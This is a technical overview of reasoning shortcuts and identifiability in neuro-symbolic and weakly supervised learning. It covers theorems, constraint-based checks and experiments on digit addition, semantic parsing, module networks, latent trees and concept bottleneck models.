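The overview first states that the true extractor is not identifiable if two different extractor outputs lead to the same label probabilities. A model reaches the maximum likelihood if and only if it gives the same label probabilities as the true process for essentially every input. The proof replaces one of the two outputs with the other wherever the true extractor gives it. The resulting extractor is wrong but still reaches the maximum likelihood, however much data there is.

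This argument assumes that the network can represent any function from pictures to concepts, so it applies to the middle column of the table and not to the last one. The counting theorem is more useful because it takes the limits of the network into account. It gives the number of deterministic shortcuts, meaning those that always report a single definite combination of concepts for a given scene:

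(number of learnable α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The 1 is the true reading. Changing the network changes which α are learnable, and adding training examples adds equations that α must satisfy. Whether shortcuts exist also depends on the rule. With two bits, the rule 2 × first bit + second bit gives each of the four combinations its own label, so it allows no shortcuts if all four labels occur in training. The rule "first bit or second bit" gives three combinations the same label, so it allows shortcuts.

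The count does not depend on how a system combines the rule with probabilities. All the systems the theorem covers agree with the rule when the extractor is certain, so they have the same deterministic shortcuts.

An extractor can also go wrong by being uncertain. Given a red light and no pedestrian, it could assign probability 1 to the red light and 0.5 to a pedestrian. The car stops either way, so the label probability is still 1. Marconato and colleagues showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that any mixture of two deterministic solutions is also a solution in systems that sum probabilities, so two deterministic solutions imply infinitely many mixed ones.

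But not every network can express every mixture. Mixing the true reading of 01 equally with its flip gives 01 and 10 half the time each. A network that gives independent probabilities for the two bits can only set both to 0.5. It then also produces 00 and 11 a quarter of the time each, so the label is wrong half the time.

If there are no deterministic shortcuts, a condition called extremality ensures that there are no mixed ones either. It concerns cases where the extractor divides its probability between two combinations of concepts that lead to different labels. Extremality requires the highest label probability in such cases to be lower than it is under at least one of the two combinations alone.

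Summing probabilities satisfies this condition. The digits (0, 1) sum to 1 and the digits (0, 2) sum to 2. If an extractor gives each pair a probability of 0.5, each sum also gets a probability of 0.5, whereas either pair alone would give its sum a probability of 1. A layer that picks the most probable pair and adds its digits would violate the condition. An extractor could give the true pair a probability of 0.6 and a wrong pair 0.4, and the layer would still output the right sum with certainty, so training would not push the extractor to correct the 0.4.

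By the positive theorem, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the true concept extractor if there are no deterministic shortcuts and extremality holds. Digit addition with one shared classifier and all 100 pairs in the training data meets both requirements. Exclusive-or with a shared function does not, because flipping both bits leaves the label unchanged.

### What the theorems take for granted

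Besides a correct rule, both the count and the guarantee need assumptions about how the data arise.

The concepts must contain everything in the input that matters for the label, a condition the overview calls completeness. It fails if the list of concepts is too short. If drivers in the training data also stop for dogs, and the model has only the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian", the true values of those two concepts will not explain every stop. A model trained to reproduce the labels would fit them better by classifying some dogs as pedestrians.

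Each input must also determine one set of true concepts. This assumption is reasonable for clear pictures of digits. It fails for a messy digit that could be a 4 or a 9, or for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, where even a perfect extractor could give only probabilities.

The rule must then give exactly one label for each combination of concepts. Addition does this, but traffic rules often permit more than one action, such as driving on or turning left. Marconato and colleagues warn that in that case there may be uncertain solutions that are not mixtures of deterministic ones, and these may be the only solutions. Counting deterministic shortcuts would then miss them.

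The guarantee also covers only models that reach the maximum likelihood on the full data distribution. It doesn't show whether training will reach that maximum, or how good the concepts are in a model that gets 99% of the labels right. The overview restates two other lines of work on how errors in the labels relate to errors in the concepts.

### When the labels are nearly right

To measure how much a label narrows down the concepts, Yang and colleagues (2024) count the concept combinations it rules out and average this count over the labels in the data. In the driving task with three concepts, "go" rules out 7 of the 8 combinations and "stop" rules out only 1. If each label applies to half the pictures, the average is 4. The highest useful value is 7, which would mean that every label leaves exactly one combination.

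They prove that whenever the average is below this maximum, some extractor has zero label error but unbounded concept error. The concept error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts. It is about 6.9 if that probability is one in a thousand, and it goes to infinity as the probability goes to zero. The extractor can therefore be completely confident in the wrong concepts.

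The theorem describes the worst extractor that fits, and it assumes that the network can represent any function. Digit addition also falls below the maximum, since most sums can come from several pairs of digits, but a shared classifier trained on all pairs can fit their sums only by classifying every digit correctly. The theorem identifies tasks where labels alone don't guarantee good concepts, but it doesn't predict what a particular network will learn.

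Wang and colleagues (2023) studied extractors that apply one shared function to each of k separate parts of the input, as in the last column of the table above. They call a rule unambiguous if, when all k parts have the same value, changing that shared value always changes the label. Addition is unambiguous because different shared values give different sums, such as 4 + 4 and 5 + 5. Exclusive-or of two bits is ambiguous because 00 and 11 both give 0. Parity of three bits is unambiguous because 000 gives 0 and 111 gives 1.

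If the rule is unambiguous and the label error is small, the share of wrong concepts is at most about a constant times the k-th root of the share of wrong labels. If the rule is ambiguous, every concept can be wrong even when every label is right, as happens with the flip.

A rough argument shows where the root comes from. Suppose a classifier misreads a 4 as a 9 in one picture out of 10. If it sees two independent pictures of a 4, it misreads both as 9s one time in 100, and the sum is then always wrong. Many other mistakes also give wrong sums, but some can cancel out. So a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of about 10%.

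Long inputs give weak information about their parts, and the number of training examples in the paper's guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε^k, where ε is the acceptable concept error. Halving ε requires about 4 times as many examples if k is 2, and about 64 times as many if k is 6.

The argument also requires the repeated values to appear in the training data. If the data contains only the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, 59 wrong readings of the digits fit, even though the rule is still addition and the classifier is still shared. An unambiguous rule therefore doesn't prevent wrong readings if the training set omits the pairs that would use it.

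### Checking a task before training

Counting by hand works for four digits, but checking anything larger for shortcuts calls for a program. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for values that meet a list of conditions. Each kind of input, such as "pictures of a 4", is a variable, its value is the concept the network reports, and each training label is a condition on those values. The task has no shortcuts if the intended assignment is the only solution.

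If swapping two concepts still satisfies the conditions, there is a shortcut. But Takemura and colleagues show that a shortcut can exist even when no such swap works. In their example, three inputs have the values 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one, counting 0 as the successor of 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all work, but swapping any two values breaks a condition. The same is true of the digits after the third example, 4 + 3 = 7. Any two of the six remaining readings disagree about all four digits, so no single swap turns one into another.

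Takemura and colleagues prove that, if different inputs must get different concepts, deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut can be verified quickly, but proving that there are none requires excluding every alternative, which is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. No known method does this efficiently in all cases. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a formula true.

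They also give a repair algorithm. A solver searches for a shortcut, meaning an assignment other than the intended one. If it finds one, the algorithm picks an input on which the two assignments disagree and adds a condition requiring the intended value for that input. It repeats this until no shortcuts are left. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so the number of rounds is at most the number of shortcuts.

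In their example, four inputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the labels say only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. Eight assignments fit. Fixing the first digit as 0 leaves two, and fixing the second as 1 leaves only the intended one. The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest repair, and a more general version of that problem is NP-hard. Someone also has to know the right values to fix, so the repair amounts to providing a few concept labels. (A later section deals with how many such labels a model needs.)

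The assumption that different inputs get different concepts can hide shortcuts. One benchmark task uses the digits 0 to 4 with the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the true reading fits under the assumption, but without it a network could also read a 2 as 3, a 3 as 2 and a 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The algorithm can search with or without the assumption. For a real network, searching without it is safer, because ordinary training doesn't prevent the network from giving two digits the same value.

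### Tasks of realistic size

Not every task is as hard as the worst case, and solvers often handle large problems with favourable structure. The size of the search is still a serious obstacle. With k yes-or-no concepts there are 2^k combinations, and an unrestricted extractor can report each of them as any other. The driving data set BDD-OIA has 21 such concepts, or about 2.1 million combinations, and the number of possible remappings has about 13 million digits.

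The overview describes a tool, countrss, that turns the conditions into a logical formula and estimates the number of the formula's solutions, with a statistical guarantee that the estimate is close to the true count. The tool assumes that the extractor processes each concept separately, because otherwise the formula would have orders of magnitude more logical variables than current solvers can handle.

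A count of zero is therefore reassuring only for extractors that keep the concepts separate, as a shared digit classifier does. It does not cover a network that produces all 21 concepts together from a whole street scene, even though such networks have the most ways to learn a shortcut.

A check that takes less computation is to train several models until they all predict the labels well, then compare their concepts. If the task has no shortcuts and the models fit the data perfectly, they must predict the same concepts. So if they predict different concepts for the same picture, the labels have not determined that picture's concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are enough, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

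### How often trained models take shortcuts

Training might still avoid the wrong solutions counted above. Marconato and colleagues tested this in their 2023 experiments on three-bit parity and digit addition, with every combination of concepts in the training data. For each method, they trained new models until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then measured what share of those 30 had learned a shortcut.

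They used three systems. DeepProbLog sums probabilities as in the marginal likelihood. The Semantic Loss trains an ordinary network with a penalty for concepts and labels that break the rule. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

| Share of models with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, concepts not kept separate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
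| Digit addition, concepts not kept separate | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, concepts kept separate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros match the count for a shared function, which allows only the true reading in both tasks. In the other two rows, the extractor is free to mix the parts of the input, and shortcuts are the normal outcome even with complete data.

The number of wrong remappings that fit is also a poor guide to how likely a model is to learn the true one. In digit addition, around 10^78 wrong remappings fit, so a model that picked a fitting solution at random would essentially never find the true one, yet about 3% of the DeepProbLog models and 17% of the Semantic Loss models did. Training evidently favours some solutions over others, presumably because networks more easily learn to treat similar pictures alike, but this preference was far too weak to rely on.

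Processing the digits separately was not enough to determine the concepts when the training data were incomplete. In the experiment with 16 digit pairs described in the first section, all the models processed the digits separately, but their concept scores were still close to zero.

Another experiment kept the pictures the same and changed the rule. The models saw only three pairs of digits and learned to predict their sum, their product, or both. With sums, the F1 score on the digits was 0.0 for all three systems. With products, it was 37.6 for DeepProbLog, 76.1 for the Semantic Loss and 78.1 for Logic Tensor Networks, although the last two always misread one of the digits. With both labels, all three scored above 98. The counting theorem predicts this, since a wrong reading of the digits now has to give both the right sum and the right product.

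The evidence from real driving scenes is harder to interpret. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog used the 21 concepts to predict which of four actions, such as moving forward or turning left, were possible. Trained on the actions alone, it scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Training the extractor on concept labels instead and then freezing it raised the concept score to 60.3 but lowered the action score to 64.8.

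The 39.4 should therefore be compared with about 60, because the extractor did not score much higher even with direct supervision. Some of the concept annotations were also poor, especially those needed for left turns. A reasoning shortcut by definition fits the labels perfectly, but this model scores only 71.4 on them, so ordinary learning errors may account for part of the gap. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the score. For some actions, the model predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene, much like the extractor that classifies every hazard as a red light.

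## Learning programs, modules and parse trees from answers alone

In digit addition, the hidden step is a pair of numbers, but it can also be a whole procedure. Semantic parsing, for example, translates a sentence into a program that a computer can run on a table, a database or a description of an image. If the training data contain only questions and answers, the program is the latent variable z.

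*Toward Code Generation* (Lee, Gottschlich and Roth, 2021) traces how researchers came to train parsers this way. In the 1970s, semantic parsers matched sentences against hand-written patterns. From the 1990s, parsers learned from sentences that people had paired with programs, but preparing the pairs was laborious. Clarke and colleagues later trained a parser using only a yes-or-no signal for whether the program's result was right. On a standard set of geography questions, it was competitive with parsers trained on the programs themselves.

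### Search, execution, filtering and update

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, use a table of race results as an example, shown here with its columns in a different order:

| Year | Event | Time | Position | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 400m | 47.12 | 2nd | Hungary |
| 2003 | 400m | 46.69 | 1st | Finland |
| 2005 | 400m | 46.62 | 11th | Germany |
| 2007 | relay | 182.05 | 1st | Thailand |
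| 2008 | relay | 180.32 | 7th | China |

The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and the answer is Thailand. Training repeats four steps. The model searches for candidate programs, and the computer runs each one on the table. A filter discards any that don't return Thailand, and an update makes the rest more probable.

A correct program takes the last row with the position "1st" and returns its venue, Thailand. A spurious one takes the first-place row with the longest time. It also returns Thailand, because the 2007 win was in a relay, which took longer than the 400 metres in 2003. Another spurious program subtracts 1 from the year in the last row and returns the venue for the resulting year, 2007, without using the positions. A program that takes the earliest first place returns Finland, so the filter removes it.

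The filter can only keep programs that the search has found, and beam search often misses the correct one. Pasupat and Liang avoided this by merging partial programs that give the same result on the table. For example, "the last first-place row" and "the first relay row" both select the row for 2007, so a larger program gives the same answer whichever one it contains. The search has to explore only one and can fill in the other afterwards. This method found the program written by a human annotator for 76% of 300 questions, compared with 53.7% for beam search.

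The better search also finds more spurious programs. For each question, it returned an average of about 25,000 programs that gave the right answer. Some were different ways of writing the correct program, which had about 3,000 equivalent versions on average.

The update can weight the surviving programs in different ways, and the system in Cheng and Lapata (2018), *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, uses two. One network generates programs and trains on the sum of the survivors' log-probabilities, which weights each survivor equally. A separate ranker trains on the marginal likelihood, which gives more weight to survivors that are already more probable.

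### How a second table changes the gradients

A spurious program usually stops giving the right answer when the table changes. In one altered table that Pasupat and Liang generated, the first places are in Germany in 2003, with a time of 180.32, and in China in 2005, with a time of 47.12. The correct program now returns China. The program that looks for the highest time and the one that takes the earliest first place both return Germany.

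Suppose the model gives these three programs the same probabilities as the three equations in the football example, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The gradients for the original table are then the same as before. On the altered table, only the correct program gives the right answer, so its posterior probability is 1.

| | Last first place (correct) | First place with the highest time (spurious) | Earliest first place (wrong) |
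|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Gradient, original table | +0.15 | +0.45 | −0.60 |
| Gradient, altered table | +0.90 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Sum | +1.05 | +0.15 | −1.20 |

With both tables, the correct program's summed gradient is seven times the spurious one's, instead of a third of it. Adding the summed gradients to the logits once gives probabilities of about 0.35 for the correct program, 0.43 for the spurious one and 0.22 for the third. On the next step the spurious program's gradient is negative, and the probabilities become 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12.

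The spurious program still gains a little on the first step, because it gives the right answer on the original table. Training can prevent this by treating the two tables as a single example and keeping only programs that are right on both. The gradients are then +0.90, −0.30 and −0.60 from the start.

### Remedies from 2016 to 2023

Altered tables are easy to generate, but someone has to supply the answers. Pasupat and Liang made 30 altered tables per question by resampling the cells in each column, then grouped together all programs that gave the same answers on all 30. This left an average of 1,237 groups per question. They then chose five of the tables and had crowd workers answer the question for each.

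The most useful tables are those on which the groups disagree. Suppose eight groups remain, each equally likely to be the correct one. If all eight give the same answer on a table, asking a person for the answer rules out nothing. If four groups give one answer and four give another, the person's answer rules out four. The selection rule minimises the expected uncertainty that remains,

(1 / |Q|) Σ_t |F_t| · log |F_t|

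where Q is the set of groups and F_t is the set of groups that answer t. With logarithms to base 2, the uncertainty is 3 bits in the first case and 2 bits in the second. It would be zero if all eight groups gave different answers.

With perfect answers on the five tables, the filter removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. Crowd workers made mistakes and sometimes interpreted a question differently on the altered table. Their answers eliminated the correct group in 9% of the examples and every program in 11.3%. In the other examples, they removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. Allowing each program one disagreement with the workers reduced the share of examples that lost every program from 11.3% to 3%, but removed only 78% of the spurious programs. These figures don't measure how well a parser trained on the remaining programs would perform. With about 25,000 candidates per question, the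 8% of spurious programs that survive could number more than a thousand.

Spurious programs are even more common if the label is only "true" or "false". In the Natural Language Visual Reasoning data set (NLVR), the label records whether a sentence such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall" is true of an image of coloured shapes. A program unrelated to the sentence has about a 1 in 2 chance of giving the right label. NLVR pairs every sentence with four images, so *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) rewards a program only if it is right on all four, which reduces the chance of rewarding an unrelated program to about 1 in 16.

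On the development set, their full system labelled 85.7% of the images correctly. Its consistency, the share of sentences for which it labelled all four images correctly, was 67.4%. When they rewarded programs for each image separately, accuracy fell to 58.2% and consistency to 11.2%. Always answering "true" gives an accuracy of 55.3%.

But Goldman and colleagues' system learned from more than labels. They had paired 106 sentence templates with program templates by hand and used them to generate about 6,000 training pairs. They also let sentences with the same template share information about which programs had worked. Without these aids, a parser trained from scratch reached 53.2% accuracy, worse than always answering "true".

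Cheng and Lapata also checked programs against the question itself, by training a second network to reconstruct the question from the program. A program that looks for the highest time should score poorly, because it gives this network little basis for producing the word "last". The network starts out untrained, so its scores do not affect the parser during the first part of training. It also learns from programs that the parser proposes, so if the parser consistently paired "last" with the highest time, the network could learn the same mistake.

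Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, compared programs for related sentences. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share a phrase, so their programs should share the corresponding part. They added a reward for this overlap. They also redesigned the existing programming language because it often required different code for the same phrase in different sentences. Together, the two changes raised consistency on the hidden test set from 64.3% to 74.0%.

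In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) needed no new answers. They ran all the surviving programs for a sentence on images from other training examples and discarded those whose results differed too much from the majority's. The idea is that correct programs produce the same results, while spurious ones go wrong in different ways. They also widened the search to find enough candidate programs for the vote. The table shows their results and those of the earlier parsers, averaged over two test sets.

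| Parser for NLVR | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | 64.5% |
| Base parser used by Gupta and colleagues | 62.8% |
| Base parser with the redesigned language | 69.9% |
| The same, with the reward for shared phrases | 72.5% |
| Redesigned language and wider search, without the reward | 74.0% |
| The same, with filtering by majority vote | 75.2% |

The redesigned language brought the largest gain, 7.1 points. When the same phrase always corresponds to the same code, a correct program for one sentence makes correct programs for other sentences more likely, and does so more reliably than a spurious program. Filtering by majority vote added 1.2 points, but on the table questions that Pasupat and Liang used, it raised test accuracy only from 44.5% to 44.8%.

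To see what the vote had removed, Lee and colleagues labelled the programs for 30 training sentences by hand. Almost everything the filter discarded was spurious, but it kept 60% of the spurious programs. A stricter threshold removed 82% of them but made the final parser worse, possibly because it discarded too many correct programs early in training. Weighting the votes by the model's own probabilities lowered consistency to 72.5%, below the result with no filter, probably because of the familiar problem that spurious programs that start with higher probability gain more weight.

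Even people can disagree about which program is correct. For the sentence "There are 2 black blocks", Lee and colleagues counted it as an error when the vote preferred "at least 2" to "exactly 2". Goldman and colleagues, in an earlier error analysis of the same data set, counted "exactly 2" as the mistake.

The parsers in these experiments were small by later standards. By 2023, as Lee and colleagues noted, models pre-trained on large collections of tables and text were already doing very well on table questions. (A later section covers language models trained on final answers.)

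### When the program is given but its steps are learned

In the programs above, every function has a fixed meaning, so "count" always counts. A neural module network replaces the functions with small neural networks called modules, which learn their behaviour from the final answers. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

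The find module receives the word "dogs" and gives every candidate box in the image a probability of containing a dog. The filter module should lower the probabilities of boxes whose dogs are not black. If the two counts are equal, the answer is "true".

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether the modules perform the operations they are named for. They used NLVR2, in which each sentence describes a pair of photographs, and gave the model the correct program for every sentence, so any error had to come from the modules. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should select. An F1 score from 0 to 1 measures how well the model's boxes match the annotators' boxes. The highest possible score is 0.89 because the model can select only from boxes proposed by an object detector.

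| Model | Accuracy | F1 of the modules' boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable network without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting module with few parameters | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with each module's words encoded separately | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same as the few-parameter model, with find and filter pre-trained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
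| Few parameters, separate encoding and pre-training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network had the modules that performed their individual tasks worst. Its counting module received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could do some of the finding and filtering itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the final count of three was still right. A counting module that only adds up probabilities cannot compensate for such errors, because it outputs three only if the earlier modules supply probabilities that add up to three.

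That still doesn't determine which boxes they select, since any three boxes give the right count. A module's input can also include too much information from the rest of the sentence. In a sentence about llamas eating, the find module for "llamas" selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the network's representation of "llamas" also included the word "eating". Subramanian and colleagues therefore encoded each module's words separately from the rest of the sentence.

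On a different set of image questions, the find and filter modules received direct supervision through pre-training on labelled object locations. This raised the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.36 while accuracy stayed at 69.6%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the improvement. The find module still had difficulty with rare objects, scoring 0.05 on safety pins compared with 0.71 on dogs.

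The results were similar for questions about written passages. A model trained on answers and some programs had an error of 11.2. Adding automatically generated labels for the modules that find numbers and dates reduced the error to 6.5, and the answer score rose from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing raised the error to 8.4. Without a module that picks the largest number, a question about the longest touchdown becomes just "find touchdown", so the find module has to pick the longest one itself.

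Subramanian and colleagues compared each module's output with human annotations and called this a measure of "module-wise faithfulness". By the definitions in the first section, it is a test of correctness. Faithfulness and correctness are connected here because the program serves as the explanation. If the module named "find dogs" returns only the black dogs, then "find the dogs, then filter for black" wrongly describes how the model reached its answer.

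The program fixes which modules run, what they receive and where their outputs go. It doesn't determine how they divide the work, because several divisions can give the same answers. Modules with less capacity and less information rule out some of these divisions, and labels for the intermediate outputs rule out others. In these experiments, even both together left the F1 score far below 0.89. (A later section asks whether better modules also handle new combinations better.)

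### Parse trees without a treebank

A parse tree groups the words of a sentence into phrases. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two possible trees. If "the man with the telescope" is a phrase, the man had the telescope. If "saw the man" is a phrase and "with the telescope" attaches to it, the speaker saw him through the telescope. A tree-structured neural network combines the words' vectors into one vector for the whole sentence, in the order given by such a tree.

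In latent tree learning, the tree is z, and the label might be whether one sentence follows from another. The model has to learn both which steps to take and what each step does, whereas in the earlier examples one of these was fixed. A semantic parser learns which steps to take, but the programming language defines what each one does. The module networks for photographs were given the steps and had to learn what each one does.

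Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, trained two such models on nearly a million sentence pairs. RL-SPINN learns its trees with REINFORCE, and ST-Gumbel uses an approximate gradient. The researchers compared the learned trees with those in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of sentences parsed by hand. ST-Gumbel, the more accurate model, agreed with these trees about as often as chance would predict, and its trees varied widely between training runs. Its trees tended to be shallow and to group the first two words and the last two words of a sentence, but these patterns didn't match any grammar the researchers knew.

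This is probably because the part of the network that combines the vectors can adapt to almost any grouping, so the labels provide very little information about which tree is grammatical. A tree-structured network got 68.2% of the sentence pairs right with trees from a conventional parser and 68.0% with random trees. ST-Gumbel scored 69.5%, and an ordinary network that reads the words in sequence scored 69.1%.

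It is also uncertain whether grammatical trees are the right structure for these tasks. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, cites several studies in which using a parser's trees made results worse, and others in which pre-training on such trees or penalizing departures from them did not help. Some researchers who inspected the learned trees thought their departures from standard grammar might be useful for the task.

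These results leave open whether the models could find the right trees if the labels depended on them. Nangia and Bowman (2018) built the *ListOps* data set to test this. Each example is a nested calculation on single digits, such as [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], and its label is the result, here 9. The model has to learn what the symbols mean as well as how to group them.

A mistake can still produce the correct label. In this example, the maximum would be 9 whatever digit the inner list evaluated to. But wrong trees should cause many wrong answers over 90,000 training examples with deep nesting. The network's design also favours the intended tree, which combines each list from the left. If the network combined from the right, it would have to keep the entire list until it reached the operation at the front.

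| Model on ListOps, best run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tree-structured network given the true trees | 98.7% |
| Ordinary sequential network | 74.4% |
| RL-SPINN, learned trees | 64.8% |
| ST-Gumbel, learned trees | 61.0% |

Both latent tree models did worse than the network with no trees. Across four runs of each model, the trees from different runs agreed with one another hardly more than random trees do. The F1 score between RL-SPINN's trees and the true ones ranged from 18.5 to 71.1, compared with 24.2 for random trees. Nangia and Bowman suspect that the models kept changing how they parsed, so the part that does the arithmetic never had stable groups to learn from. Here the problem was training, since the true trees would have given far better answers.

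Later models overcame it. The model in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (2019) separates learning the tree from learning the operations and reached nearly perfect accuracy. The model in *Ordered Memory* (2019) answered 99.9% of the test examples correctly and recovered the true trees with an F1 score of 100%, and three runs gave the same result. A model can therefore learn the correct tree from answers alone when wrong trees lead to wrong answers. On the sentence pairs that Williams and colleagues used, random trees barely reduced accuracy, so a better training method alone would probably not have recovered English grammar from those labels.

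## Concept models that also learn the rule from concepts to labels

A radiologist grades arthritis in a knee by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrow gap in the joint. A concept bottleneck model imitates this in two steps. Its extractor scores each named concept in the X-ray, and its rule computes the grade from those scores alone. In digit addition, a programmer supplied the rule, but a concept bottleneck model learns it from data because there is often no exact formula to write down.

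Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models for knee X-rays, with 10 clinical concepts, and for photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They had concept labels for every training example, so their z was fully supervised. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- In independent training, the extractor learns from the concept labels, and the rule learns from the true concepts.
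- In sequential training, the extractor learns first, and the rule then learns from the extractor's scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ favours accurate labels over accurate concepts.

| Training | Error in knee grade (scale 0 to 3) | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
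| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the X-rays and, with joint training, lowered accuracy on the birds by only a few points. The design was supposed to make explanations faithful by construction. The rule's only input is the scores, so a list of them includes everything about the picture that determined the label. A network that predicts concepts and labels side by side lacks this property, because changing its concept outputs has no effect on its label.

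The argument relies on each concept score measuring only the concept it is named after. A score trained without concept labels can be completely unrelated to that concept, and even one trained with them can carry information beyond it.

### Changing the concepts and the rule together

If a driving model learns its own rule and has no concept labels, its extractor could output 0 for "red light" when the light is red and 1 when it isn't, and its rule could stop the car at 0. The model would predict the same labels as if 1 meant red and the rule stopped the car at 1. So at best, the labels determine the concepts up to renaming, and a person has to work out afterwards what each output means.

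*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) defines this best case. Each learned concept must match one true concept, though the slots may be reordered and the values renamed one-to-one. The learned rule must undo these changes and then apply the true rule, including to combinations of concepts that never occur in training. A model that fits the training labels perfectly without meeting this definition has a joint reasoning shortcut.

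When the rule is fixed as exclusive-or, an extractor that sees both bits at once has 15 shortcuts. If the model also learns the rule, it can choose among all 16 rules that turn two bits into a label. A rule that outputs 0 for k of the four combinations and 1 for the rest allows k² × (4 − k)² extractors, and adding these up over the 16 rules gives 168 pairs of extractor and rule that fit. Eight of these pairs only swap the slots or flip the values of a bit, and the other 160 are joint shortcuts.

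If the same function reads each bit separately, only two pairs of function and rule fit the labels. The rule is exclusive-or in both, but one function reads the bits correctly and the other flips both. The flip counts as a shortcut when the rule is fixed in advance, because 0 and 1 already have set meanings. It is harmless here because the rule is learned too, so the flip only swaps the names of the two values.

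Larger tasks allow far more shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues analysed a task in which the label indicates whether the sum of two digits is odd. Even with only a few small digits, they counted 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

In one of these shortcuts, both the extractor and the rule are wrong. Suppose the training data contains even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, in that order of digits, but no even–odd pairs. The extractor can output 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one, and the rule can subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct labels for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1. For a 4 followed by a 5, it gives −1, but the label should be 1 because the sum is odd.

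The rule can also be wrong when the concepts are right. If no training picture shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the model may learn a rule under which the car drives on when both are present, which could not happen with a fixed rule.

Concepts with continuous values allow even more freedom. Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, point out that a model can replace the true features with linear combinations of them and predict just as well. For example, if the label depends on 3a + b, the model can learn u = a + b and v = a − b and compute 2u + v, which is the same number. Neither u nor v corresponds to a single original feature, so no renaming recovers a and b. (A later section explains how modelling the inputs can remove this freedom.)

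### When both parts are recoverable

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the right concepts and the right rule, up to renaming. This guarantee needs the same assumptions about the data and the same extremality condition as the guarantee for fixed rules, but each shortcut is now a pair of an extractor and a rule.

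Digit addition passes this test when both digits share a classifier and all 100 digit pairs are included. The ten pairs of identical digits have ten different sums, so the classifier must assign a different symbol to each digit. The labels then determine the rule's output for each pair of symbols.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on addition, on the odd-or-even task with all 100 pairs, and on rendered scenes of coloured objects. Before scoring the concepts, they matched each learned value to the true value that fitted it best, so models were not penalised for naming the values differently. Scores are F1, from 0 to 1. Deep Symbolic Learning is a neuro-symbolic system that learns its rule as a truth table.

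| Task and model | Labels | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, concept bottleneck without concept labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sum, Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even, concept bottleneck without concept labels | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Odd or even, Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Odd or even, DeepProbLog with the rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
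| Scenes, concept bottleneck without concept labels | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Deep Symbolic Learning's score of 0.07 is the same as that of a classifier that uses one symbol for all the odd digits and another for all the even ones. Only two of the ten digits could then match a symbol, each with an F1 of about 0.33, which averages to 0.07 over all ten. The model had evidently learned little more than whether each digit was odd.

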